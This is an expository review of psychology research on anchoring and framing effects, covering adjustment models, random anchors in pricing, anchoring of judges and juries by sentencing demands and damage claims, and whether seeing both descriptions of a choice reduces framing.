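If people adjust in steps, they should be less anchored when they have longer to take them. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned this into a formal model. Written compactly, it says:

adjustment after t seconds = s × (the smaller of n and the number of whole steps completed in t seconds)

Here s is the size of each step and n is the number of steps a person takes before stopping. Suppose someone starts at 1,930 physicians, comes down by 200 every two seconds and stops after six steps. After five seconds they have taken two steps and are at 1,530. After twelve seconds they reach 730, and more time makes no difference. In this model, a successful warning would have to make people take more steps or larger ones. A deadline would leave people closer to the anchor by stopping them before they had taken all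 their steps.

The researchers tested the effect of time limits in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found none. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below a given figure. Half had about two minutes for the whole task. High anchors produced estimates 1,629 km longer than low anchors with the time limit, and 1,507 km longer without it. The difference is in the predicted direction but tiny compared with the spread of answers (d = 0.09, plausible range −0.20 to 0.38). This study alone does not refute the model, because people under time pressure could have taken their steps faster. But the deadline also made no difference in the other studies, which limited the time for each question.

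The usual anchoring effect disappeared in two of the studies. When people clicked on a line to show the distance between two cities, raising the anchor by 100 km lowered their estimates by about 56 km. When they chose between two possible answers to a counting task, the anchor had no effect. These results count against any theory that anchors change what people believe, because a changed belief should affect people's answers however they give them. But the anchor was also marked on the line, which may have led people to click away from that spot.

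Röseler and colleagues recommend discarding the current version of the adjustment model, though they still think some adjustment model is the field's best hope. They consider the selective accessibility model already falsified, citing *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory* (Harris, Blower and colleagues, 2019) among other papers. Because the mechanism is so uncertain, it is hard to predict what kind of warning should work.

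### Averages across the literature

The anchoring effect is much better established than the explanations for it. A large international project reported by Klein and colleagues in 2014 replicated the effect using the standard task from Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), in which people compare a quantity with a high or low figure and then estimate it. Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 results and found an average effect of g = 0.825, where g is d corrected for small samples. If the estimates followed a bell curve, the average person who saw a high anchor would give a higher estimate than about 80% of those who saw a low one. The effect was still large after the researchers allowed for extensive publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results.

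But the average combines very different experiments, and almost 94% of the variation in their results can't be explained by chance. Effects were smaller, or absent, when the anchor was a random number, when it referred to a different quantity from the one being estimated, and when people came across it without having to compare it with anything. They were also smaller in studies that paid for accuracy or tried to remove the bias. So the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the most famous demonstration of anchoring, used a kind of anchor that tends to have less effect than most.

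A meta-analysis cannot easily show why the effects differ. For example, studies that pay participants for accuracy often measure what people will pay for goods, and such studies differ from those using trivia questions in many other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* addressed this with a preregistered experiment on 1,968 people that varied many features of the task. Attempts to remove the bias reduced anchoring here too. Incentives had little or no effect, which suggests that their apparent benefit in the meta-analysis came from something else about the studies that used them. Anchoring was weaker when the anchor was less informative about the answer and when participants felt they knew more about the subject. It was stronger when they also had a distracting task, although the 2024 replications by Röseler and colleagues found no such effect.

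This weighs against the old claim that nothing reduces anchoring. It is not direct evidence about warnings, because it averages over all attempts to remove the bias, which can include other techniques, such as considering the opposite. The metastudy's results also fitted adjustment better than selective accessibility, but they fitted equally well with "noise" accounts, in which an anchor has more influence when a person's own guesses are more scattered.

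### Numbers that people barely notice

If a number could influence people without their noticing it, nobody could warn them about it in time. Two studies from the 2000s reported such an influence from numbers that flashed on a screen too briefly to read. Röseler, Schütz and colleagues, in *Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, repeated both studies with larger samples and found no effect in either. In one, 165 people estimated the price of a middle-class car while either 10,000 or 40,000 flashed up for 33 milliseconds at a time. Estimates averaged about €19,400 among those exposed to the higher number and about €24,400 among those exposed to the lower one. This difference was in the opposite direction to anchoring and well within chance. Some participants could make out the numbers, so this was not a pure test of subliminal exposure, but visible numbers should have made anchoring more likely.

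The evidence for anchoring by visible but irrelevant numbers is also weak. Critcher and Gilovich reported in 2008 that numbers in people's surroundings could sway their estimates even when nobody asked them to think about those numbers. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021), a blog post, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the effect does not hold up. Its author then learned that Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo had reached the same conclusion from a meta-analysis and new experiments in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (2020).

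Wilson and colleagues' own results suggest why. Students who checked only whether their identification number was in red or blue ink showed a small effect, while those who compared it with the number of physicians showed a large one. In another experiment, copying out seven numbers near 4,500 did not affect students' estimates of how many of their fellow students would get cancer, but copying out 35 such numbers raised them. A number mentioned once in passing probably affects someone's judgement much less than one they have had to think about.

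### Random numbers and prices

The other well-known claim is that random anchors affect how much people will pay. In a 2003 study by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, 55 students turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price and said whether they would buy various goods at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each. The 20% of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 among the 20% with the lowest.

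Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, tried to reproduce this in a laboratory, using random numbers that the students generated on a computer. First, 79 students stated the least they would accept for each of six goods. Those with the highest numbers asked 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as those with the lowest for five of the goods, and 2.9 times as much for the sixth, a financial calculator. When another 78 students stated the most they would pay, the calculator's ratio was only 0.7, which suggests that the 2.9 was a fluke. The researchers found no anchoring when people priced simple gambles.

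Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2019), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, made the randomness even more obvious. Each of 316 participants rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and then stated the lowest price they would accept. Those who rolled higher numbers asked for €6.07 on average and the others for €5.79, a difference that chance could easily produce.

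The researchers also compared 19 studies of anchoring in which people's stated prices had real consequences. Anchors had a clear effect when they carried information about the good's value, or when participants could have thought they did. In one earlier study, about a third of participants had considered even their social security number informative. Anchors that were obviously random had no effect. Ioannidis and colleagues conclude that people mistake worthless information for useful information, rather than mechanically absorbing random numbers into their valuations. A warning that explains where the number came from could correct that mistake.

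Their evidence on obviously random anchors comes from only two research teams, their own and Fudenberg's. But more recent work on prices points to smaller effects than the early studies reported. A replication of *A field experiment to estimate the effects of anchoring and framing* found that the anchor changed householders' offers for rainwater management equipment by 3.4%, with a plausible range from −3.4% to 10%.

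The results on factual questions are harder to explain as a mistake about information. Participants watched the wheel of fortune spin, and Wilson and colleagues told students that their identification numbers were random. In both cases people then compared the number with the answer, which may have suggested that it was relevant after all. But the people who rolled dice for the wine made a similar comparison, and it had no such effect on them. This may be because they had some idea of what a bottle of wine was worth to them, whereas the students had almost no idea how many physicians were in the phone book. An experiment could separate these explanations by having people roll dice before estimating something they know little about, with warned and unwarned groups large enough to measure how much of any effect remains.

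## Irrelevant numbers before experienced judges and juries

In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested whether random numbers would sway German legal professionals. The students who guessed the number of physicians in the phone book knew almost nothing about the question, and little depended on their answers. A criminal judge, by contrast, has a penal code to consult, practice in applying it and a duty to ignore irrelevant information.

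### A prosecutor's demand set by dice

*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the two experiments that made the randomness clearest. In one, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read a case file about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were told that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. They said whether it was too low, too high or just right, and then passed sentence as if they were the judge. According to The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*, the average sentence was about four months after the low demand and about six after the high one. The demands differed by six months and the sentences by about two, so about a third of the difference in demands carried over into the sentences.

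Some of these professionals may not have believed that the number was random, so in the other experiment junior lawyers with some experience of criminal cases rolled dice themselves and wrote the result on their questionnaires as the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to produce a three or a nine, and the lawyers who rolled a nine gave longer sentences. When asked afterwards whether the number was relevant to their decision, 79% said no. Englich thinks that some of the other 21% said yes because they realised the number had influenced them, not because they thought it should. Some retellings of the study wrongly describe these participants as judges.

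Both experiments were small. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), lists 39 participants for the first and 52 for the second, with effects of d = 0.71 and d = 0.80. Both effects are large, but with only 39 people the plausible range for the first runs from almost zero to about 1.4.

Neither experiment can show how much it helps to know that a number is random, because every participant had been told. A 2015 study by Andreas Glöckner and Englich comes closer, since it compared relevant anchors with irrelevant ones. For one of its experiments, Bystranowski and colleagues give effect sizes of d = 1.49 for relevant anchors and 0.74 for irrelevant ones, which would mean that about half the effect remains when the anchor is irrelevant. But each figure is based on 44 participants, and their plausible ranges overlap widely. *Combined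 Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021) cites the same study as having found no anchoring from clearly irrelevant numbers.

The procedure may also have inflated the effect. Before passing sentence, participants had to say whether the demand was too high or too low, which no court asks of a judge. In another of Englich's experiments, a spectator in the courtroom shouted either "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!" Imhoff and Nickolaus note that in that study the anchoring effect could disappear when participants did not have to evaluate the demand. The meta-analysis lists two effects from it, 0.92 and 0.16, which apparently come from the versions with and without the question, respectively.

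Professionals who regularly handled criminal cases were about as anchored as those who did not, and felt more certain of their sentences. Their certainty was unrelated to how much the demand had influenced them. But the samples were too small to show that experts and novices are equally biased. One study, whose judges averaged fifteen years of practice, had 16 participants. Englich also cites Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale's 1987 study, in which listed prices swayed estate agents' valuations of a house despite their experience. However, a listed price is normally some evidence of a house's value, while a dice roll is irrelevant to a shoplifter's sentence.

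### Fining a roadhouse by its address

A much larger study tested a plainly irrelevant number, a street address. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2026), in *Anchoring’s Absurd Influence on Judging*, report that it influenced the decisions of 563 judges. *The Bizarre Effects of Anchoring*, their earlier account in The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the details for 526 of them. The judges had to fine a music venue that had disturbed its neighbours by putting a band on its outside deck late in the evening. Half read about "Roadhouse 58" and half about "Roadhouse 11,866", each named after its address. The median fine was $1,000 for the first and $1,683 for the second.

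The number in the second address was more than 200 times the number in the first, and the median fine was 1.7 times as large. Chance alone would produce a difference like this about four times in a hundred, so the evidence is moderate. Seven judges, less than 3% of their group, imposed a fine of exactly $11,866. They can hardly explain the gap, because the size of the highest fines doesn't affect a median. Since both versions contained a number, the study doesn't show whether the high address raised the fines or the low one reduced them.

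The researchers did not ask the judges to compare the address with a fine, so the result fits poorly with the evidence that numbers people merely come across have little or no effect. One difference is that the number was part of the venue's name, so the judges could not read about the case without noticing it. The researchers did not warn the judges about the number, and presumably saw no need to.

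### Numbers that a judge has ruled out

In court, an opponent can object to an irrelevant number and the judge can rule it out. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015), which involved more than 600 trial judges from three countries, included this situation in one of its studies.

The first three studies tested anchors that arise in ordinary procedure. Judges imposed shorter sentences when they had to state them in months rather than years, and they awarded more compensation when they knew of a legal cap on it. Their sentence in one case also influenced their sentence in the next. American military judges gave an average of 1.15 years for a threat with an unloaded gun when they sentenced it first, and 1.61 years when they sentenced it just after an unrelated manslaughter. They gave 8.52 years for the manslaughter when it came first and 6.65 when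 it came second. Judges in Arizona and the Netherlands also punished a minor assault more severely after sentencing the manslaughter, but the order had no significant effect on their manslaughter sentences. The military judges were all new to the bench, which may or may not explain the difference.

In the fourth study, which tested a remedy, 242 Ohio judges decided how much to compensate a schoolteacher whose right arm was amputated after a delivery truck hit his car. In some versions, the teacher mentioned in passing that he had seen "a victim like me" receive either $150,000 or $10 million on a court television show. The materials told the judges that the defendant had objected to this remark as irrelevant and that they had upheld the objection.

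Half of the judges also read about a newspaper article on three real awards in Ohio: $214,000 for a lost thumb, $1.05 million for an amputated leg and crippling back pain, and $11 million for quadriplegia with severe brain damage. The researchers favoured the scale distortion account of anchoring, and hoped these examples would give judges a reliable scale for turning injuries into dollars.

| Sum on the television show | Median award without the article | Median award with it | Mean award without the article | Mean award with it |
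|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $500,000 | $750,000 | $741,000 | $1,079,000 |
| None stated | $750,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,278,000 | $1,828,000 |
| $10 million | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,483,000 | $1,841,000 |

Among judges who did not see the article, the inadmissible remark moved the median award by $250,000 in either direction. How well the article worked depends on the statistic. The gap between median awards after the high and low figures halved, from $500,000 to $250,000, while the gap between mean awards rose 3%, from $742,000 to $762,000. Medians are the safer guide because a few enormous awards can dominate a mean. But when Rachlinski and colleagues analysed the square roots of the awards, which also limits the influence of extreme values, they found no clear effect of the $10 million figure in the first place, and the article did not remove the effect of the low one.

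The article also raised awards generally, even from judges who had heard no sum from the television show. That could be another anchoring effect, since two of the article's three figures were above $1 million. It could equally be the remedy working as intended, since a judge who learns that a lost leg brought $1.05 million has a good reason to award about that much for a lost arm.

This design can't show what effect the objection had, because there was no version in which the judge let the remark stand. Earlier experiments by the same team have similar limits and results. In one, judges who knew of an offer made in settlement talks moved their awards towards it, even though the researchers had reminded them that such offers are inadmissible. In another, the defendant asked federal judges to dismiss a serious injury case on the frivolous ground that it was worth less than $75,000. Judges who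 had to rule on this motion later awarded 29% less than those who did not.

### The defence lawyer's own number

A prosecutor's sentencing demand can influence even the defence lawyer, who would be expected to correct for it. In 2005, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave 42 legal professionals a rape case in which the prosecutor demanded either 12 or 34 months, and asked what sentence they would recommend for the defence. Those who read the higher demand recommended longer sentences for their own client (d = 1.25). None said they had tried to accommodate the prosecutor. The strategies they described included countering the prosecution and asking for an acquittal.

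The researchers then gave another 42 participants the prosecutor's demand along with a recommendation that one of these defence lawyers had made in response to it. The sentences again followed the prosecutor's demand. Statistical analysis suggested that the demand influenced sentences mostly by shifting the defence lawyer's recommendation, which then passed on the demand's effect instead of counteracting it. That inference is uncertain because the researchers did not vary the defence's number independently of the prosecutor's.

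Better arguments did not help the defence either. In an experiment by Englich and Viola Rost, the shoplifter's defence gave either three strong arguments or three weak ones, as rated beforehand by experienced judges. Participants could tell which arguments were strong, but their sentences followed the prosecutor's number and showed no effect of argument quality.

Englich suspected that speaking second puts the defence at a disadvantage. When the defence spoke first and asked for one month, the prosecutor's demand in the shoplifting case no longer had a detectable effect. She suggested that courts might reconsider the order of speeches, but acknowledged that judges would then probably be biased towards the defence's number.

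The order of speeches made no difference in Imhoff and Nickolaus's larger, preregistered experiment. They asked 475 German law students to sentence a man who had killed his partner's lover with a bottle, after reading demands from both sides. The students were not asked whether either demand was too high or too low. When the prosecution asked for 153 months, students gave about 103 months on average if the defence asked for 75, and about 85 if it asked for 27. Lowering the defence's demand by 48 months therefore took about 18 months off the average sentence. The defence's demand influenced sentences at least as much as the prosecution's.

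A counter-demand may correct the average sentence without correcting individual ones. Demands of 105 and 75 months have the same midpoint as demands of 153 and 27, and they produced similar average sentences. But individual sentences typically differed from the average by 14 to 21 months with the closer pair and by about 30 months with the more distant pair. Imhoff and Nickolaus infer that some students followed one number and some the other, but the spread would look much the same if every student considered both numbers and they weighted them differently. In either case, when a defendant's lawyer answers an extreme demand with an opposite extreme, the sentence depends more on which judge hears the case.

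### Ignoring, attacking or countering a claim for damages

American defence lawyers also worry that if they name a figure, jurors may hear it as an admission of fault. In a 2016 jury simulation, John Campbell and colleagues showed people a shortened medical malpractice trial in which the plaintiff asked for either $250,000 or $5 million for harm such as pain and suffering. The defence ignored this figure, attacked it as outrageous, or said that if the jury awarded anything, it should be only $50,000.

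The counter-figure did not make jurors more likely to hold the defendant responsible. *Anchors Away* (Magnus and Funderburg, 2026), a handout for defence lawyers, reports that the counter-figure also reduced the overall award by 43% compared with ignoring the plaintiff's number, and by 76% compared with attacking it. If both percentages describe the same trials, jurors awarded more than twice as much when the defence attacked the number as when it ignored it. One speculative explanation is that an attack makes jurors think about the number for longer.

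Campbell and colleagues found that the replies differed when the plaintiff asked for $250,000, but that none effectively countered the $5 million demand. The handout does not separate the two demands, so its percentages are a poor guide for a lawyer facing a very high claim. Bystranowski and colleagues list two comparisons from this research, in which the demand had a very large effect (d = 1.71 and 1.19). A high demand reduced the plaintiff's credibility somewhat, since jurors were slightly less likely to find the defendant responsible, but the larger awards more than made up for this. The jurors decided alone, and the researchers combined their answers by computer to imitate a jury, so the simulation leaves out any effect that discussion among twelve jurors might have on their numbers.

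A 2018 study by Stein and Drouin compared three ways the defence can respond to an anchor: ignoring it, countering it with another figure, or identifying it, which is the closest of the three to pointing an influence out. In the meta-analysis, the effect of a high figure rather than a low one is d = 0.25 when the defence ignored it, 0.21 when the defence identified it and 0.76 when the defence countered it. Identifying the anchor would leave a remaining share of 0.84, but this ratio means little because neither of the first two effects is clearly different from zero, so there may have been no anchoring to remove. The larger effect after a counter-figure is surprising, but with about 120 people in each comparison it could be a fluke.

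Defendants often call the plaintiff's figure excessive, but this does not seem to cancel its effect. Plaintiff Magazine's *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award* describes a 2010 experiment by Bradley McAuliff and Brian Bornstein in which the defence told all jurors that the plaintiff wanted an "excessive amount". Jurors still awarded the most when the plaintiff asked for $175,000 as a lump sum or expressed it as $10 an hour, and the least when she named no figure or expressed the same total as $7,300 a month. The defence's complaint may have reduced all of these awards, but the experiment could not test this because no group heard the demand without it.

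Other tests of counter-figures have had mixed results. Magnus and Funderburg list a 2002 study by Ellis in which a defence figure reduced the award and a 2006 study by Decker in which it changed neither the award nor the finding of fault. They still advise lawyers to offer a figure. According to the street-address study, counter-anchors are ineffective because people tend to focus on one of the available numbers. Imhoff and Nickolaus inferred something similar about their law students, but the average sentence the students gave still fell when the defence asked for less. A counter-figure could therefore be worth offering even if it doesn't free any individual from an anchor.

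Shaw and Larson (2026), in *Requesting Less, Winning More*, describe plaintiffs' lawyers who have begun to drop claims for modest medical bills just so that jurors never see the low figure. The judge then excludes the bills as irrelevant, and the plaintiff often wins a large award for the remaining harm. These cases show that these lawyers believe low numbers anchor juries, but they are weak evidence that the tactic works, because nobody knows what the same juries would have awarded after seeing the bills.

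### Whether a demand is also evidence

Across 93 effects from 8,549 participants, Bystranowski and colleagues found an average effect of d = 0.58 when comparing people who saw an anchor with people who saw none, and 0.91 when comparing a high anchor with a low one. The second figure should be larger, because the two anchors can move judgments in opposite directions. Both averages may be too high, since there were signs of publication bias, and results varied considerably between studies. They also found preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the relevance of the anchor affect how strongly people are anchored. They had predicted that professionals would be less anchored than laypeople, which would be hard to reconcile with Englich's finding that experience does not help. But their professional group included law students, and few studies compared professionals and laypeople directly.

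All of these experiments used hypothetical cases. A judge sentencing a real defendant has more reason to think carefully, and Imhoff and Nickolaus accept that the imaginary setting probably strengthened the effect of the demands. In court records, real sentences do rise with prosecutors' demands, but this doesn't establish that the demands caused the increase, because prosecutors ask for more when the crime is worse.

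A judge may also have good reason to give a demand some weight. The prosecutor has read the file and knows what similar offenders have received, so the demand is partly another expert's opinion. A sentence between the two sides' demands may be easier for both to accept. A plaintiff's claim can likewise indicate how badly someone was hurt. However, in a 1996 study by Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein, larger claims led to larger awards without making the injury seem any worse, which counts against this explanation. That evidence is thin, since the meta-analysis lists only 11 to 14 people for each of the study's comparisons.

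If judges treat a demand as information, an opponent can rebut it, but rebuttal won't help if the number sways them whatever they think of it. Most of the larger experiments used demands from the parties, which could influence judges in either way. The dice experiment almost completely ruled out that the number served as information, but it included only 52 junior lawyers. The street-address study used a meaningless number and hundreds of judges, so it is the best evidence that something other than information sways them, but its result only just reached statistical significance.

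## Framing when both descriptions are seen

A defence lawyer can counter a high demand by proposing a lower number. Someone countering a frame can describe the same options the other way round. If only the wording moved the listener, seeing both descriptions should reveal that. In experiments, people who see both do become more consistent, though many do so by repeating their first answer.

### The disease problem

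In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman gave one version of the disease problem to 152 students and the other to 155, and told both groups to assume that the scientific estimates were exact.

| Version | Certain programme | Gamble | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | One-third chance that 600 people will be saved, two-thirds chance that nobody will | 28% |
| Lives lost | 400 people will die | One-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that 600 people will | 78% |

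The two certain programmes are equivalent because if 200 of 600 people are saved, 400 die. The two gambles are also equivalent, and their expected result is the same as the certain one, with ⅓ × 600 = 200 people saved and ⅔ × 600 = 400 deaths.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the value of saving n people grows with the square root of n. Saving 200 for certain is then worth about 14.1, while the gamble is worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2. If the badness of losing n people grows in the same way, a certain loss of 400 comes to 20 and the gamble to only 16.3. The certain programme therefore looks better as a rescue, and the gamble looks better as a way to avoid deaths.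 (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.)

The effect replicates reliably but is usually smaller than in 1981, when the wording moved choices by 50 percentage points. The international project that replicated anchoring in 2014 also tested the disease problem on more than 6,000 people and found an effect of d = 0.60, about half the original size. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (LeBoeuf and Shafir, 2003), 28% of the Princeton students tested chose the gamble in the lives-saved version and 68% in the lives-lost version.

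### Giving the same person both versions

All of these experiments compared separate groups, so no participant could notice a contradiction. Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, gave both versions to the same 31 students, who rated their preference between the programmes from 1 to 10. Their ratings differed between versions in 65% of cases. Frisch then showed them the versions side by side and asked whether people should treat them alike, and only 10% said no. Even if all of that 10% had given different ratings, more than four-fifths of the students whose ratings differed accepted that they should have matched. The 65% is probably too high, because it counts any change on a ten-point scale, however small.

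Students saw a real difference between the two versions of some problems. In another of Frisch's problems, they imagined developing a painful tennis elbow and estimated how often they would still play. Most said they would play more if they had paid $300 to join a club, and about three-quarters said the payment should make a difference, although according to economic theory money already spent should not. Frisch called this a pseudo framing effect because people thought their answers should differ, and the disease problem a true one because they thought their answers should be the same.

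In two further experiments that Frisch published in 1993, a smaller share of the people who had answered the disease problem inconsistently said that its versions deserved the same treatment. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, give the figures as 69% in one experiment and 47% in the other.

LeBoeuf and Shafir gave both versions to 292 students about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between and new names for the programmes. 72% of the students chose the same programme both times. Three-quarters of those who switched did so in the direction the wording would predict, so about 21% of all students showed the framing effect and 7% showed its reverse, a net effect of 14 percentage points. In the students' first answers, the effect was 32 points, since 25% chose the gamble in the lives-saved version and 57% in the lives-lost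 version. The remaining share of the effect is therefore 14 ÷ 32, or about 0.44.

This makes the second description look more helpful than it was. The 14 points are an average over first and second answers, and since the wording moved first answers by 32 points, it must have moved second answers by about −4. A student's second answer therefore barely depended on the description they were then reading. Many students who had first read about lives saved kept their cautious choice when they read the lives-lost version, and many who had started with lives lost kept the gamble. Their answers were consistent, but the first description had influenced the choice they kept. LeBoeuf and Shafir call this kind of consistency "an artifact of sorts".

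The same distinction affects how to read a well-known result by Keith Stanovich and Richard West. In 1998 they reported that people with greater cognitive ability were less prone to framing, which they measured by whether people answered both versions of a problem alike. According to LeBoeuf and Shafir, the proportion who did so on the disease problem was similar to their own 72%. But Stanovich and West did not report whether people with greater ability were less swayed by the first version they read. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's experiment, 79% of students who enjoyed effortful thinking were consistent on the disease problem, compared with 65% of the rest, yet the first description had swayed both groups equally. Thomas and Millar cite this finding as support for the idea that framing effects come from automatic rather than analytic thinking, but it supports that idea only for people who can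 compare both descriptions.

People also have to notice the connection between the two versions. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago explain in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs* that researchers usually separate the versions with filler questions or a delay, because they assume that people who see the purpose of the test will override their first answer. When Irwin Levin and colleagues left a week between versions in a 2002 study, how much people enjoyed effortful thinking no longer predicted how consistently they answered.

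### Telling people that only the wording differs

McKenzie and colleagues pointed the frame out to participants in an experiment. People rated how lean some ground beef was after reading that it was "85% lean" and again after reading that it was "15% fat", and 45% changed their rating. The researchers then showed everyone both descriptions, explained that they differed only in how they expressed the fat content, and let people revise their answers. Only 15% of participants did so, mostly to make their ratings match, so at least two-thirds of the inconsistent people remained inconsistent. After participants read one argument that the wording should not matter and another that it should, only 2% changed their ratings.

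A similar experiment used a slightly modified disease problem, and people read one version straight after the other. 71% of people chose the certain programme when it was described in terms of lives saved, and 55% when it was described in terms of lives lost. About 20% switched in the expected direction. The researchers again set the versions side by side and explained that only the description differed. People rated how reasonable it was to answer the two versions differently on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.4 overall and 1.3 among those who had switched. Arguments for and against consistency barely changed these ratings.

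These results come from the 53% of participants who passed a fairly hard comprehension question, and the effect of an argument depends on how well it is written. McKenzie and Sher also have a theory to defend, having argued for years that responding to a frame can be sensible. Even so, many participants saw exactly what had changed between the descriptions and did not think they had anything to correct, and the experiments separate awareness from acceptance better than earlier ones did.

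### Thinking harder, and being warned

In LeBoeuf and Shafir's other experiment, 365 students answered up to seven framing problems, each in one version only, and half had to give reasons for their choices. The wording affected choices in every problem, and giving reasons did not reliably reduce the effect in any of them. If the effect came from carelessness, giving reasons should have reduced it. Giving reasons seemed to increase the effect in a choice between surgery and radiation for cancer, but the researchers ran 28 tests of this kind, so one such result could easily be chance.

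Earlier studies were less clear. In a 1997 study by Winston Sieck and Frank Yates, people who had to justify their choices were less affected by framing, but only after thinking about the problem for 50 minutes. Even then, a gap of 18 percentage points remained on the disease problem. LeBoeuf and Shafir's literature review also found that experts were as susceptible as novices, and that people with money at stake were as susceptible as those without.

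Explicit warnings have had more success, though few researchers have tested them. In experiments that Fei-Fei Cheng and Chin-Shan Wu published in 2010, a mild warning about framing helped people who felt involved in the decision, while less involved people needed a stronger one. Listing pros and cons may also work. Sammy Almashat and colleagues reported in 2008 that the framing effect in medical decisions disappeared when young adults first wrote down the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment, though the effect may only have fallen below statistical significance. Listing pros and cons may help more than giving reasons because it makes people look for something in favour of the option they are about to reject, whereas a reason can repeat what the frame made attractive. Neither study has had the kind of large replication that warnings about anchors have had.

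### Survival rates and death rates

Patients rarely hear their doctors describe a risk in more than one way. In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, graduate students and physicians to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of every 100 people who had surgery, 90 survived the operation, 68 were alive after a year and 34 after five years. With radiation, all 100 survived the treatment, 77 were alive after a year and 22 after five. When people saw these figures as survival rates, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when they saw the same figures as deaths. This is presumably because the difference between ten deaths during treatment and none seems larger than the difference between 90 survivors and 100. Physicians showed the effect too, and LeBoeuf and Shafir found a similar shift among students, from 27% to 51%.

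One remedy is to give patients both sets of figures. McNeil and colleagues tried this in 1988, and LeBoeuf and Shafir count it among the methods that have had some success against framing. It may not reveal what a patient would prefer without any frame, but it keeps the doctor's wording from determining the choice on its own.

### Two intuitions about one tax

Sometimes the conflict remains even when both descriptions are clear. The economist Thomas Schelling described a case in 1981. A tax code can treat couples without children as the norm and give a reduction to those who have a child. Most people say the reduction should not be larger for rich couples than for poor ones. But the code could equally treat couples with a child as the norm and add a surcharge for those without. Most people then say that poor childless couples should not pay as large a surcharge as rich ones.

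Let P be how much more a poor couple pays without a child than with one, and let R be the same difference for a rich couple. These differences are the reductions in the first code and the surcharges in the second. The first answer requires P to be at least as large as R, and the second requires P to be smaller than R, so no tax code can satisfy both.

LeBoeuf and Shafir gave each of 173 students one of the two versions. They scored an answer 1 if the student wanted the larger amount for poor families, −1 if the student wanted the smaller amount for them, and 0 if the student wanted equal amounts. The average was 0.45 when the difference was described as a benefit and −0.90 when it was described as a surcharge. This was statistically the clearest of their seven framing effects. Anyone who follows the algebra can see that one of the answers must be given up, but not which one, and each still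 seems fair when one rereads the description that prompted it.

In 1984, Kahneman and Tversky reported the same experience with the disease problem. People who had contradicted themselves reread both versions and still wanted the certain programme in one and the gamble in the other, while also wanting to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to a visual illusion that persists after the viewer has measured the lines. McKenzie and colleagues object that Kahneman and Tversky gave no figures for how many people felt this way. The participants McKenzie and colleagues studied seem to have been much less troubled.

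### When an opponent supplies the other frame

In politics and in court, people usually hear from more than one side. In 2004, James Druckman tested how this changes framing effects, using several standard problems including the disease one. Some participants read one description and then, before choosing, a restatement in the opposite terms. Others first discussed the problem in groups whose members had either all read the same description or read different ones. Framing effects were strong among people who read one description with no restatement or discussion. They largely disappeared after a restatement or a discussion in a mixed group. Discussion reduced them less when everyone in the group had read the same description.

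Earlier experiments with groups had given mixed results. Milch (2009) compares two of them and notes a key difference. In one, people saw the same frame alone and then in the group, while in the other, the group's frame sometimes differed from the one they had seen alone.

Druckman's result looks much better for the opponent than LeBoeuf and Shafir's, where the first description still influenced students' second answers. This is likely because Druckman's participants saw both descriptions before they chose, while the Princeton students had already committed to an answer when they saw the second. A counter-frame probably helps most before the listener has decided. However, Druckman's groups both read the same two descriptions and differed only in the order they read them, so the lack of a gap shows only that the order hardly mattered.

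Political scientists often use "framing" in another sense, and Druckman (2001) complains that researchers use the word loosely. A newspaper might present a proposed rally by a racist group as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public safety. These frames draw attention to different considerations, so neither restates the other, and a reader could reasonably give weight to both. Such emphasis frames work much like ordinary arguments. Druckman surveyed the evidence and found some isolated cases of incompetence, but concluded that citizens on the whole use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way.

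Dennis Chong and Druckman studied competition between emphasis frames in 2007, using issues such as a racist group's rally and a proposal to limit urban growth. They had other people rate the frames beforehand so they could test strong ones against weak ones. When two strong frames opposed each other, opinions fell somewhere in the middle. When a strong frame opposed a weak one, opinions followed the strong one, even if people read the weak one more often. A weak frame could even push people towards the other side.

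This is encouraging for anyone who hopes the better case will win, but we can learn little from it about frames like those in the disease problem. Answering "free speech" with "public safety" adds a consideration the listener may not have thought of, whereas answering "200 will be saved" with "400 will die" adds no fact. The opponent can only hope that the listener will feel the pull of both descriptions or notice that they are the same. Even with emphasis frames, the stronger arguments were the ones people found more convincing, which were not necessarily the better ones.

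### What a choice of words gives away

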